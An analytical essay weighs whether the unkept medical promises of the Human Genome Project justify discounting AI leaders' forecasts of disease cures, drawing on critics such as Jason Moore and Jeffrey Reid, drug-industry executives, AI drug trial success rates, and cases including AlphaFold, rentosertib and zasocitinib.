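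Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* also quotes him as saying that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. But in Sertkaya and Berger's figures, only about a fifth of development time comes before human trials, so even if AI designed a compound in an afternoon, patients would still wait most of a decade for the drug.

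Hassabis was more cautious when he posted about the interview that week, writing that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease", according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. But his drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the slogan "Solve all disease" on its website. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to Fitt Insider's *Isomorphic Labs Aims to Solve All Disease* (2026).

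In *Abundant Intelligence*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought up cancer to argue for more data centres. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might figure out how to cure cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. He argued that nobody would want to choose between the two, so he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. *Sam Altman*, a September 2025 post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quoted the passage and asked whether he was a visionary, a "hype machine" or both.

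| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | Five to ten years after powerful AI arrives |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | End of disease within reach | About 2035 |
| Altman, September 2025 | A way to cure cancer, given enough computing power | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures for most major diseases | 2031–2036 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past" | Before late 2036 |

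All of these except Altman's are impact claims, about what patients would receive. Altman's is about what AI could work out, and it is the only one without a deadline. Clinton's promises in 2000 had no deadlines, and Collins, the scientist, supplied the dates, whereas the heads of AI companies have mostly given the dates themselves.

### Jason Moore and the excitement of 2003

Jason Moore, whose research applies AI to genetic data, made the genome comparison before any of these forecasts, while directing the Institute for Biomedical Informatics at the University of Pennsylvania. He left the university in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was writing about an earlier generation of AI.

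His USA Today opinion article, *Artificial intelligence won't solve all of medicine's great problems*, opens with the joy of scientists and doctors at the end of the genome project. He wrote that people expected researchers to soon find and remove the causes of common diseases, as if each disease had one gene and one solution. He quoted Collins's prediction of "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in another 15 or 20 years, and added that it was never going to be that easy.

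Moore's description is a little unfair to Collins, who included warnings about common diseases in his forecasts, but it is a reasonable account of what the public heard from Clinton and Blair.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, he compared the excitement about AI in health care with that of 2003, and advised people who expected AI to cure deadly diseases within a few years to lower their expectations. He added that AI had been part of medicine since the 1970s and had been used on genome project data for decades, "with limited success". That record is stronger evidence than the comparison with 2003 because it concerns AI's own results on the same problem, but the AI of those decades could do far less than later systems.

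Moore also thought that AI had some advantages over the genome project, because AI programs can look for patterns and rare mutations in whole populations, while the project's scientists, he wrote, had data from a single human body. This advantage is limited, because a better program can find the weak effects of common variants more efficiently but can't make them stronger.

His advice was to "meter our excitement" and set realistic goals, and he wrote that medicine might then still reach some of the heights people had hoped for. He was recommending patience, which is the mildest correction to AI forecasts that the genome comparison can support.

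In January 2020, a journalist made the same connection in Health News for Lives' *A machine-versus-doctors fixation masks important questions about artificial intelligence*. The article begins with the genome card that Ari Berkowitz found in a 1996 newspaper scenario for medicine in 2020. Berkowitz tells the journalist that scientists knowingly overpromised the medical benefits of sequencing, and that both biologists and reporters had incentives to tell simple stories about genes. The journalist then applies his criticism to headlines about AI. Berkowitz comments only on genetics and how reporters should cover it, so the article is not evidence that he doubts AI forecasts.

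Several news outlets reported that a Google program had beaten doctors at finding cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The researchers had tested it on cancers that radiologists had already found and confirmed with biopsies, so they had not shown that it could distinguish cancers that need treatment from those that don't. The comparison with genetic risk tests is quite exact in this respect, because they too can perform well in testing without making patients healthier.

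### Jeffrey Reid and promises that can be audited

Jeffrey Reid published the most developed argument of this kind, *Only a Constellation of Stars*, on 27 May 2026, two weeks after Isomorphic Labs raised its $2.1 billion. He had co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, a research unit of the US drug company Regeneron, and was about to retire. The title comes from Clinton's remark about cancer at the White House ceremony.

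Reid calls the promise to solve all disease the latest in a 55-year pattern of cure-all promises from institutions with good credentials. He writes that none of the promises was kept, though most produced "real, albeit mundane progress". That would date the start of the pattern to 1971, when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act and began what became known as the war on cancer.

His reference class is therefore much wider than the genome project, so his argument can hold even if AI has little in common with DNA sequencing. But he has selected promises to cure everything, which are the most extreme in medicine, and one would expect nearly all of them to fail. The pattern is good evidence against a claim that AI will end all disease in ten years, but much weaker evidence against a narrower forecast, such as that AI will double the number of new drugs.

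Reid also objects to the step from predicting protein structures to curing disease. In mathematics, two objects are isomorphic if they have the same structure, and he takes the company's name to imply that designing drugs with AI and understanding disease are the same problem. He argues that solving the first does not solve the second, because predicting a protein's structure is a matter of chemistry and geometry, while curing disease also requires physiology, immunology, pharmacology and trial design.

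#### Verbs and numbers

Reid writes that the Regeneron centre was set up to do roughly what Isomorphic now proposes, which is to use large amounts of data and computational biology to guide the search for drugs. But in its 2014 announcement the centre described its purpose differently, as expanding the use of human genetics for "defining disease targets and improving the drug development process". Reid calls these "verbs you can audit". An outsider can later count the targets the centre has defined and check whether they led to drugs. He says the centre never promised, in any press release or scientific paper, to cure or solve all disease.

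The distinction is useful because it depends on the wording of a promise, not on how impressive the technology is. Partial success would not fulfill a promise to "solve all disease," and without a deadline that promise can never fail. But a promise to "improve" drug development is less demanding than Reid suggests. Almost any useful result would improve it a little, so a company could always claim to have kept its promise. Collins's six forecasts for 2010 had a similar weakness. A promise to "improve" something needs a number and a date to be testable.

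The centre began with a plan to sequence 100,000 patients of the Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania. By early 2020 it had sequenced the exomes (the protein-coding parts of the genome) of a million people, which Reid says no organisation had done before. It passed two million in early 2023 and was approaching three million in 2026. Reid credits it with more than 40 new drug targets and treatment programmes for Regeneron, including genes connected with obesity, chronic liver disease and fat storage. The centre also released REGENIE, free software that other researchers use for genome-wide association studies.

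Only one of the targets Reid highlights had led to an approved drug. In 2021 the FDA approved a treatment aimed at the protein ANGPTL3 for a rare inherited form of very high cholesterol. The centre deserves only part of the credit, since other researchers had reported in 2010 that people without a working ANGPTL3 gene have unusually low cholesterol. Reid calls the centre "an unqualified success", but he is judging his own work. Still, one approval in 12 years is no sign of failure. Minikel and colleagues reported an average of 21 years from genetic finding to approval, and at that pace most of the centre's discoveries are too recent to have reached patients.

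This record is also the best reason to take Reid's doubts seriously. His team had millions of sequences, good software and a large drug company to develop the results, and patients still had to wait. However, the centre used computers mainly to find targets, so its record does not test Amodei's prediction of an AI system that does most of a biologist's work.

#### The role of incentives

Reid thinks nearly everyone in the field is trying to help, and he attributes the difference in language to "incentive architecture" rather than character. He does not accuse Hassabis or anyone else of dishonesty, and he does not exempt himself from the criticism.

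Reid's explanation fits the two organisations. Isomorphic has to persuade investors to pay for years of research before it has a medicine to sell, and Reid believes that the promise to solve all disease helped it raise the money. The Regeneron centre belonged to a company that already sold successful drugs, so it could make a modest announcement. The genome project needed money from Congress and Celera needed it from shareholders, and both also made large promises. If Reid is right, listeners learn more from asking what money a forecast is meant to raise than from asking whether the forecaster is sincere. But a forecast that serves the speaker's interests can still be correct, so incentives are a reason to check it but are not evidence that it is false.

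Reid has interests as well, since he spent more than a decade at a drug company that could end up competing with Isomorphic.

### The same history as an argument for AI

Supporters of AI also cite the genome project. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) refers to it in arguing for AI in the life sciences. Gladstone Institutes, a biomedical research organisation in San Francisco, recalls that scientists used to think of disease as the result of a broken gene and had high hopes for the first genome sequence. It does so in describing a new project in which Katherine Pollard and her colleagues will use AI to search for the causes of disease. They plan to test changes across the entire genome to learn what each letter does.

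Pollard's team thinks the disappointment after 2003 shows that biologists lacked a way to interpret the sequence, which AI may supply. Moore takes the same disappointment as a warning about new tools in general. The history alone is not enough to show which view is right. That depends on whether interpretation was the main obstacle, and for drugs, much of the delay came later, in trials.

### Sceptics who argue from other grounds

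In August 2010, the biologist PZ Myers attacked a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a widely read blog post, *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. Their dispute centered on the genome rather than the Human Genome Project's medical promises.

Kurzweil had argued that engineers could work out the brain's design by about 2030, and had used the size of the genome to estimate how complicated that design could be. The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, come to six billion bits, or about 750 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, so he thought it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and concluded that its design would fit into roughly a million lines of code.

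Myers replied that the brain's design is not written in the genome. Genes supply molecular parts and rules for using them, and the brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Nobody could work out the result from the DNA sequence alone. Lewontin had made a similar objection to Gilbert's compact disc claim in 1992. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome and had used it only to put a limit on the amount of information involved.

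Myers also made a prediction with a date, which sceptics rarely do. He said that in 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right. The version of AlphaFold that DeepMind presented in late 2020 was a major advance, but it predicted a protein's shape, not everything the protein does in a cell.

The chemist Derek Lowe, who has spent his career in drug discovery and writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, objects to comparing biology with computing. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, complained that drug companies progressed much more slowly than chipmakers. Lowe replied that people designed computer chips and understand how they work, whereas nobody designed the human body. In *AI and Drug Discovery: Attacking the Right Problems* (2021), he argued that finding compounds faster would not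 help much while about nine in ten drugs fail in human trials, often because researchers chose the wrong target or missed a toxic effect. His argument rests on this failure rate and does not depend on the promises made about the genome.

Some doctors were more concerned with exaggerated claims about what AI could already do. In the January 2020 article from Health News for Lives, the cardiologist Eric Topol called headlines about machines competing with doctors "just dumb", because no one would leave critical diagnoses to machines without supervision, though his book *Deep Medicine* (2019) is largely an argument for medical AI. In November 2026 NDTV named him and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among critics who think current models lack the understanding of biological cause and effect that reliable cures would require. NDTV's own example of a failed medical promise was the war on cancer.

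The 2020 article also cites a precedent from AI's own history. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was "quite obvious" that hospitals should stop training radiologists. By the end of 2019, according to the radiologist Hugh Harvey, about 400 AI companies had appeared in his field within five years, and no radiologist had lost a job. Because Hinton's forecast was about AI, a critic who cites it doesn't have to show that AI resembles the genome project.

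Two other physicians, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, had argued in a JAMA editorial that better data analysis would not by itself transform health care. An AI program might predict which patients will skip their medicine, but somebody still has to persuade them to take it. Collins's story of John had the same weakness. In their 2025 review *Artificial intelligence and medicine*, the physicians Peterson and Rosqvist base their doubts on the unpredictability of the future and the enormous physical resources AI needs.

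#### Drug company heads

The bluntest criticism came from drug company executives in a November 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article. A technology executive had told Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Trikafta's maker, Vertex, that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in the next seven years. "That's complete BS," Leiden said, in the part of the article that Mint carried. The article also mentions another technology executive's joke that AI researchers had taken up smoking because they were so sure that AI would cure lung cancer.

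Leiden based his view on Vertex's experience with about 50 AI companies, which it had asked to work on its data about 10,000 compounds. None had produced a working drug. He said that AI does not work by itself but is useful as a scientist's "co-pilot". newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* has the fullest account of his remarks. His figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often Vertex's own chemists succeed with similar data, since most candidate drugs fail whoever designs them. They do count against any claim that AI tools could already invent medicines unaided.

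Pascal Soriot, the head of AstraZeneca, said that disease is complicated and that expecting AI to cure cancer was "maybe a little bit of a jump". George Yancopoulos, Regeneron's chief scientist, expects AI to help in the laboratory but not to "miraculously come in and tell us how to do things". Both quotations appear in Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, which also cites Alex Devereson of the consulting firm McKinsey. He said that around a quarter of failures in mid- and late-stage drug development come from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current AI models predict poorly.

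These executives know drug development well, but they have a commercial interest in the answer. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both bought biotechnology companies. Charl van Zyl, who runs the Danish drugmaker Lundbeck, said there was always a risk that AI companies would become competitors, according to The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. Drugmakers are also paying for the technology they criticise. AstraZeneca agreed to pay the AI company Insitro $40 million upfront and up to about $1.46 billion more if their joint projects succeed. The deal is consistent with Soriot's remark, because a company can pay a lot for a useful tool without believing it will cure cancer.

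Other executives at the European industry meeting that The Business Times covered were more hopeful. Ken Macnamara, whose Scottish company Trogenix had begun an early trial of a treatment for brain tumours, said the company could not have brought the medicine to patients five years earlier. Ray Chen of GenScript Biotech explained why progress in software may be a poor guide to biology. Programmers and biologists both design, test and try again, but programmers get results much sooner.

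### How much the statements show

Moore and Reid are the only scientists here who connect the genome promises with forecasts about AI in their own words, and Reid does so as part of a longer history. Both chose to publish their opinions, so their statements don't show how common the view is among biologists. Sceptics with other reasons should not be counted with them. Leiden's complaint about AI, for example, does not depend on whether the genome project kept its promises.

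Moore and Reid were also both writing about medicine, not about the forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of the sceptics' reasons concern the difficulty of making a safe and effective drug. These reasons do not apply to warnings of catastrophe, because a person trying to do harm with AI does not need a successful clinical trial. Amodei makes both kinds of forecast, and writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. The slow pace of drug development is a reason to discount only his forecasts of cures, though a reader who distrusts his judgement in general has a reason to discount his warnings too.

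## AI's results in medicine so far

By late 2026 many biologists used AI in their daily work, but the FDA had not approved a drug from any company founded to discover drugs with AI. Amodei acknowledged in a post, quoted by the news site Transformer, that AI companies "haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". The results so far range from a program that changed protein research to a psoriasis pill that regulators are now reviewing.

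### AlphaFold and the shape of proteins

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from the order of its amino acids, is the clearest success. Laboratories can read the order fairly easily, but measuring the shape, which helps determine what the protein does, can take them months or years.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that scientists had measured. The Business Times' *AI for life science* puts the number measured over sixty years at roughly 170,000. Within two years, AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

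Transformer argues that the problem suited AI unusually well because the data were plentiful and in a standard form, researchers knew what a correct answer would look like, and laboratories could check the predictions. Few medical problems are like this. Nobody has comparable data on how cancers develop inside living patients, for example. Measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cell as it changes.

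A predicted protein shape gives drug developers a useful start, because chemists who know a target's shape can look for molecules that fit it. Constantin's *AI for Bio* describes an experiment in which software picked compounds it predicted would attach to certain proteins. About half of them did, whether the software used the measured shape or AlphaFold's prediction. But searches using the predicted shape missed many compounds already known to attach. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs, with up to nearly 80 percent accuracy. *AI for Bio* also describes a contest in which even the winners did no better than chance on compounds with an unfamiliar core structure.

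Even a perfect prediction would not tell a company which protein to target. Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug developer Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials are well-made keys for the wrong lock, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*.

The microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra gives an example of each difficulty in a Hindustan Times column. Scientists had long known that a faulty form of the protein KRAS drives some cancers, but its surface was so smooth that a drug had almost nowhere to attach. The first drug aimed directly at it won approval in 2021, nearly 40 years after scientists identified the target. Better predictions of shape might have shortened that wait. In Alzheimer's disease, companies have made drugs that clear the protein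 amyloid from the brain, but the best of them slow the decline only modestly. A better-fitting drug would not have helped much, because researchers still don't know to what extent amyloid causes the common form of the disease.

### AlphaGenome and the rest of the genome

On 28 January 2026 DeepMind published a second program, AlphaGenome, in *Nature*. It addresses one of the problems that made GWAS results hard to use: researchers often can't tell which gene a variant affects, or how.

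AlphaGenome predicts how cells will use a stretch of DNA. DeepMind trained it on the human genome sequence and the results of thousands of experiments measuring gene activity in many cell types. According to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*, it makes predictions about 11 processes. One is splicing, in which a cell skips some sections of a gene and so can make many proteins from one gene. AlphaGenome can also predict whether a mutation will shut a gene off or switch it on at the wrong time. DeepMind's researchers reported that it matched or outperformed rival programs across the board.

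One test of AlphaGenome used TAL1, a gene that helps immune cells mature and then shuts down. Mutations 8,000 DNA letters away can switch it on permanently, which can lead to leukaemia. The program predicted this effect correctly. Marc Mansour of University College London, who had spent years finding those mutations in the laboratory, called the result "quite mind-blowing". He now uses AlphaGenome in his cancer research, but he checks its predictions by experiment and finds that they are less accurate for mutations farther from the gene.

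Geneticists disagree about how useful it is. Peter Koo of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called it "an engineering marvel". Mark Gerstein of Yale expected to use it but said it was no AlphaFold. Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University saw "no value" in such programs at present, partly because he distrusts the training data. Scientists have worked for 25 years to list the places where human genes are spliced, but their databases still disagree.

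Salzberg is right that the program differs from AlphaFold, which learned from measured protein shapes. A program can't become more reliable than its data if nobody knows which data are right. But his verdict is hard to reconcile with the TAL1 result, which Mansour had established independently of any splicing database. That test is limited because the researchers knew the answer beforehand, and one success doesn't show how often the program is right about variants that nobody has studied.

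Katherine Pollard, whose own project at Gladstone also uses AI to interpret the genome, called AlphaGenome "state of the art" but a long way from use in patients. AlphaGenome predicts the effect of one mutation on one standard genome, while any two people differ at millions of places. Its nearest medical use is probably in choosing drug targets. Drugs aimed at targets with genetic support succeed more often, and a program that links variants to the right genes could help companies find more such targets.

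### What counts as an AI-designed drug

The term "AI-designed drug" has no official definition. The FDA's approval records don't classify products by whether AI helped discover them, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Constantin observes that a company can use the label if AI played any part in development, even if chemists could have done as well without it. A strict definition would require AI to have found the target and designed the molecule. Many analysts instead count every drug from an "AI-native" company, one built around AI.

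Counts of AI-enabled drugs vary. According to IntuitionLabs, an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 counted 117, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. The Business Times reported roughly 175 programmes in August 2026.

Companies and their supporters also apply the AI label after the fact. When an experimental cancer vaccine from Moderna made headlines, many people in Silicon Valley cited it as an AI discovery. Its developers had used machine learning, but human trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and laboratory work had started years earlier. By contrast, Ramy Farid, chief executive of the software company Schrödinger, says that people overlooked a successful drug "because we weren't calling it AI". The company has spent decades simulating how molecules interact and now uses some machine learning in that work.

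### Success rates in trials

The most-cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who followed drugs from AI-native companies up to December 2023. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* gives the sample sizes. The table's fifth column, calculated from those numbers, shows the range of true success rates compatible with so few drugs (a 95 percent confidence interval).

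| Phase | Drugs that finished it | Successes | Success rate | Compatible range | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% | 30–40% |

The phase I result is too good for chance alone to explain easily. The phase II result is almost uninformative, because ten drugs are too few to distinguish a large improvement from a decline.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains why the difference between phase I and phase II results might be real. AI seems to be good at designing well-behaved molecules, which helps in phase I, but success in phase II depends on biology that AI has not yet made more predictable. Another review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood targets with familiar kinds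 of molecule, so they were less likely to run into safety problems anyway. If so, part of the phase I advantage comes from choosing easier projects.

In Sertkaya and Berger's figures, about 12 percent of drugs entering phase I reach the market. If the whole advantage is real and nothing else changes, raising the phase I pass rate from 60 to 88 percent would lift that share to about 18 percent. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, hopes for a proportionally similar gain within a decade, from 8 percent to 12, with average development time falling from 12 years to about eight.

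A newer, more favourable figure comes from PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, which reports, on limited data, that 45 percent of drugs from AI-native companies advance from phase II, compared with 29 percent across the industry. Ren Feng, the chief scientific officer of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, had a commercial reason to claim a higher success rate for AI drugs. But he said in September 2026 that they had not yet shown one, mainly because too few had completed late-stage development, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

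AI has also had clear failures in medicine. The 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's drug REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's results suggested the approach would not work well. BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug failed.

About 50 AI companies worked with Vertex's data on 10,000 compounds, and none got a working drug out of it. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from one executive's spoken summary, and Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It* doesn't report what each company had to do or how long it had. The same article describes a more successful use at Bayer, whose gene therapy unit used AI to search 100 million patient records in days for the five diseases best suited to its gene-editing technology. Choosing a disease is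 an early decision, though, and Bayer still has to show that the treatments work.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

Insilico's rentosertib meets even the strict definition. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and half of patients die within three to four years. Two existing drugs slow the disease but can't stop it.

Insilico's researchers used a program called PandaOmics to search data on gene and protein activity for proteins involved in scarring, and chose one called TNIK. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that might block TNIK and filtered them for strength, safety and ease of manufacture. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the team went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months and tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy people.

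AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that Insilico took 30 months to get from the start of its target search to the end of the first human tests. Sertkaya and Berger's averages for the laboratory stage and phase I add up to 59 months, not counting the search for a target. AI may therefore have saved Insilico more than two years, although a single project can be fast for other reasons.

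*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial in patients, which randomly assigned 71 people at hospitals in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with at least one adverse event was similar in all groups, from 71 to 83 percent.

The encouraging result was in lung capacity, the volume of air a patient can force out in one breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. Both averages are very uncertain. By a rough calculation from the published ranges, the difference between the groups was 119 millilitres, with a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to about 250, so the trial can't rule out that the highest dose had no effect. Seven of the 18 patients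 on that dose had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, although Xu and colleagues considered few of these events related to treatment.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the work, told Saintsing for *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib showed no additional benefit in patients already taking one of the two existing drugs. He also noted that Insilico had used the same kinds of data to look for its target and the same laboratory models to test its drug as the rest of the industry, which had not produced a new drug for the disease in 14 years.

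A larger trial should settle whether the effect is real. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a phase III trial, which will follow 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. City News Service reports that the trial should run until the end of 2029. That is about 39 months, almost exactly the average for phase III, so AI has not shortened this stage, even if it saved time in the laboratory.

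### Zasocitinib, the drug closest to approval

The most advanced drug that anyone calls AI-designed is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger's software, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. Takeda (2026) compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two phase III trials. These are the results after 16 weeks:

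| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin at least 90% better, first trial | 61.3% | 16.8% | 5.0% |
| Skin at least 90% better, second trial | 51.9% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Serious adverse events, both trials | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

In a later trial, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a newer pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. More than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application and is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

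If the FDA approves Takeda's zasocitinib, some people will call it the first AI-designed medicine and others will say that the software mostly simulated physics. The label matters less than what the software contributed, which was a better drug for a target that drugmakers already knew. Sotyktu acts on the same protein, TYK2. Investors worry that AI will lead to more projects aimed at known targets. Bruce Booth of the investment firm Atlas Venture counts over 100 drug programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets.

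Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis runs, is much further behind. It raised another $5 billion in November 2026 but had not yet tested a drug in a person. In January, Hassabis expected its first human trials to start by the end of the year. At the end of November, the company said only that it was in late preclinical development and "gearing up for clinical trials".

### AI systems that plan research

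Designing a molecule is one step in research. Some newer AI systems take on several steps and are early versions of the "virtual biologist" that Amodei describes.

In *Nature*, the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system it built by combining AI agents that search the scientific literature with one that analyses experimental data. The researchers asked Robin for possible treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It went through 551 papers in 30 minutes, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested several of the drugs in the laboratory, and two improved the cells' ability to clear waste. Robin then analysed the results and proposed the next experiment.

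The work is notable for its cycle from idea to experiment and back. The medical result is small, because drugs that clear waste in a dish of cells may not preserve anyone's sight. Most drug candidates fail in phase II because their laboratory results don't hold in patients, and these drugs face the same risk.

Biomni, described in *Science* by a team at Stanford University, is more of a general assistant. A researcher types a request, and Biomni finds data, chooses software, writes the code and analyses the results. It processed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour, which its developers estimated would take a person about 60 hours. It also designed the DNA pieces and laboratory steps for an experiment in copying DNA, which scientists then carried out successfully. Specialists do both tasks routinely, so the benefit of using Biomni for them is that it saves time.

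Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, has automated more of the experimental cycle by connecting its robots to an OpenAI model. The model proposed recipes for making a protein, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose new ones. After six rounds and more than 36,000 combinations, the estimated cost of the protein was 40 percent below the benchmark. The robots could measure success quickly and cheaply, whereas each round of a trial testing whether a drug slows blindness would take years.

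### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had helped discover a previously unknown enzyme system. Amodei wrote that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and presented the discovery as a possible step towards curing most diseases.

Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to the company's statement, quoted in a critical opinion article in Salon, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours before one found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The enzyme and the repeating DNA come from viruses that infect bacteria.

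Nobody had shown what the new system does. It was easy to compare with CRISPR because both consist of repeating DNA next to genes for enzymes, but Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology wrote that there was no evidence the similarity extended from architecture to function. The chemist Simon Maechling complained that the press release came out before anyone understood the discovery. Even CRISPR took about 25 years to become a gene-editing tool, and most unusual bacterial and viral systems never become one.

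Other scientists questioned whether the discovery was new. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a *New York Times* article from the same month. That doesn't establish that the agents used the group's work. If they didn't, they found in less than a day something specialists had thought worth years of study, which would be an impressive search. The Copenhagen group would still have been first, though, and in either case the finding doesn't bring a treatment closer.

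### How far each result has come

In 2020, six years before the end of 2026, DeepMind introduced AlphaFold2, the version of AlphaFold that scientists around the world adopted. In 2009, six years after the genome sequence was finished, geneticists had hundreds of new variants but very few new treatments, so AI is not obviously slower than genomics was. AI has also followed a similar pattern so far, with rapid progress in the tools and much less for patients.

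The table sorts the results by stage. A tool helps researchers, a finding is a new fact about biology, a candidate is a possible drug that nobody has yet tested in people, and a treatment is a drug that regulators have approved.

| Result | Stage | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Tool | In wide use, with predictions that laboratories have checked against measured shapes |
| AlphaGenome | Tool | As good as or better than rival programs, but experts disagree about its value and it can't yet assess a patient's genome |
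| Biomni | Tool | Saves time on routine analysis, by its developers' estimate |
| Robin's drugs for macular degeneration | Finding | Two drugs helped cells in the laboratory, with no evidence yet about sight |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | Finding | Function unknown, and a Copenhagen group says it was already studying it |
| Isomorphic's drugs | Candidate | Late preclinical work |
| Rentosertib | Trial, phase III | A possible benefit in a small trial, with the larger one due to end in 2029 |
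| Zasocitinib | Trial, phase III completed | Better than placebo and two existing pills, with an FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Any drug from an AI-native company | Treatment | None approved by the FDA |

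## Does the genome record justify discounting AI forecasts?

By 2026, the deadlines had passed for nine promises about what the genome would do for patients. Only one had fully come true on time, and Collins had worded it cautiously, as a "potential" to offer tests. Both capability claims with firm deadlines, the finished sequence and the first genes for common illnesses, came true. Biologists who cite the genome project against AI forecasts are therefore right about how its medical promises turned out. Their claim that AI forecasts resemble those promises is weaker, because only some do.

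### Forecasts of what AI can do

Anyone who discounted the genome project's capability claims in 2000 would have been wrong. Forecasts of AI's abilities have a similar record, and most recent errors have been underestimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey of the institute's regular panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in predicting world events. The institute asked what score the best AI model would reach in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had together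 solved three. The advance was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest.

The panel's next miss is harder to attribute to a small test. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of the longest software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

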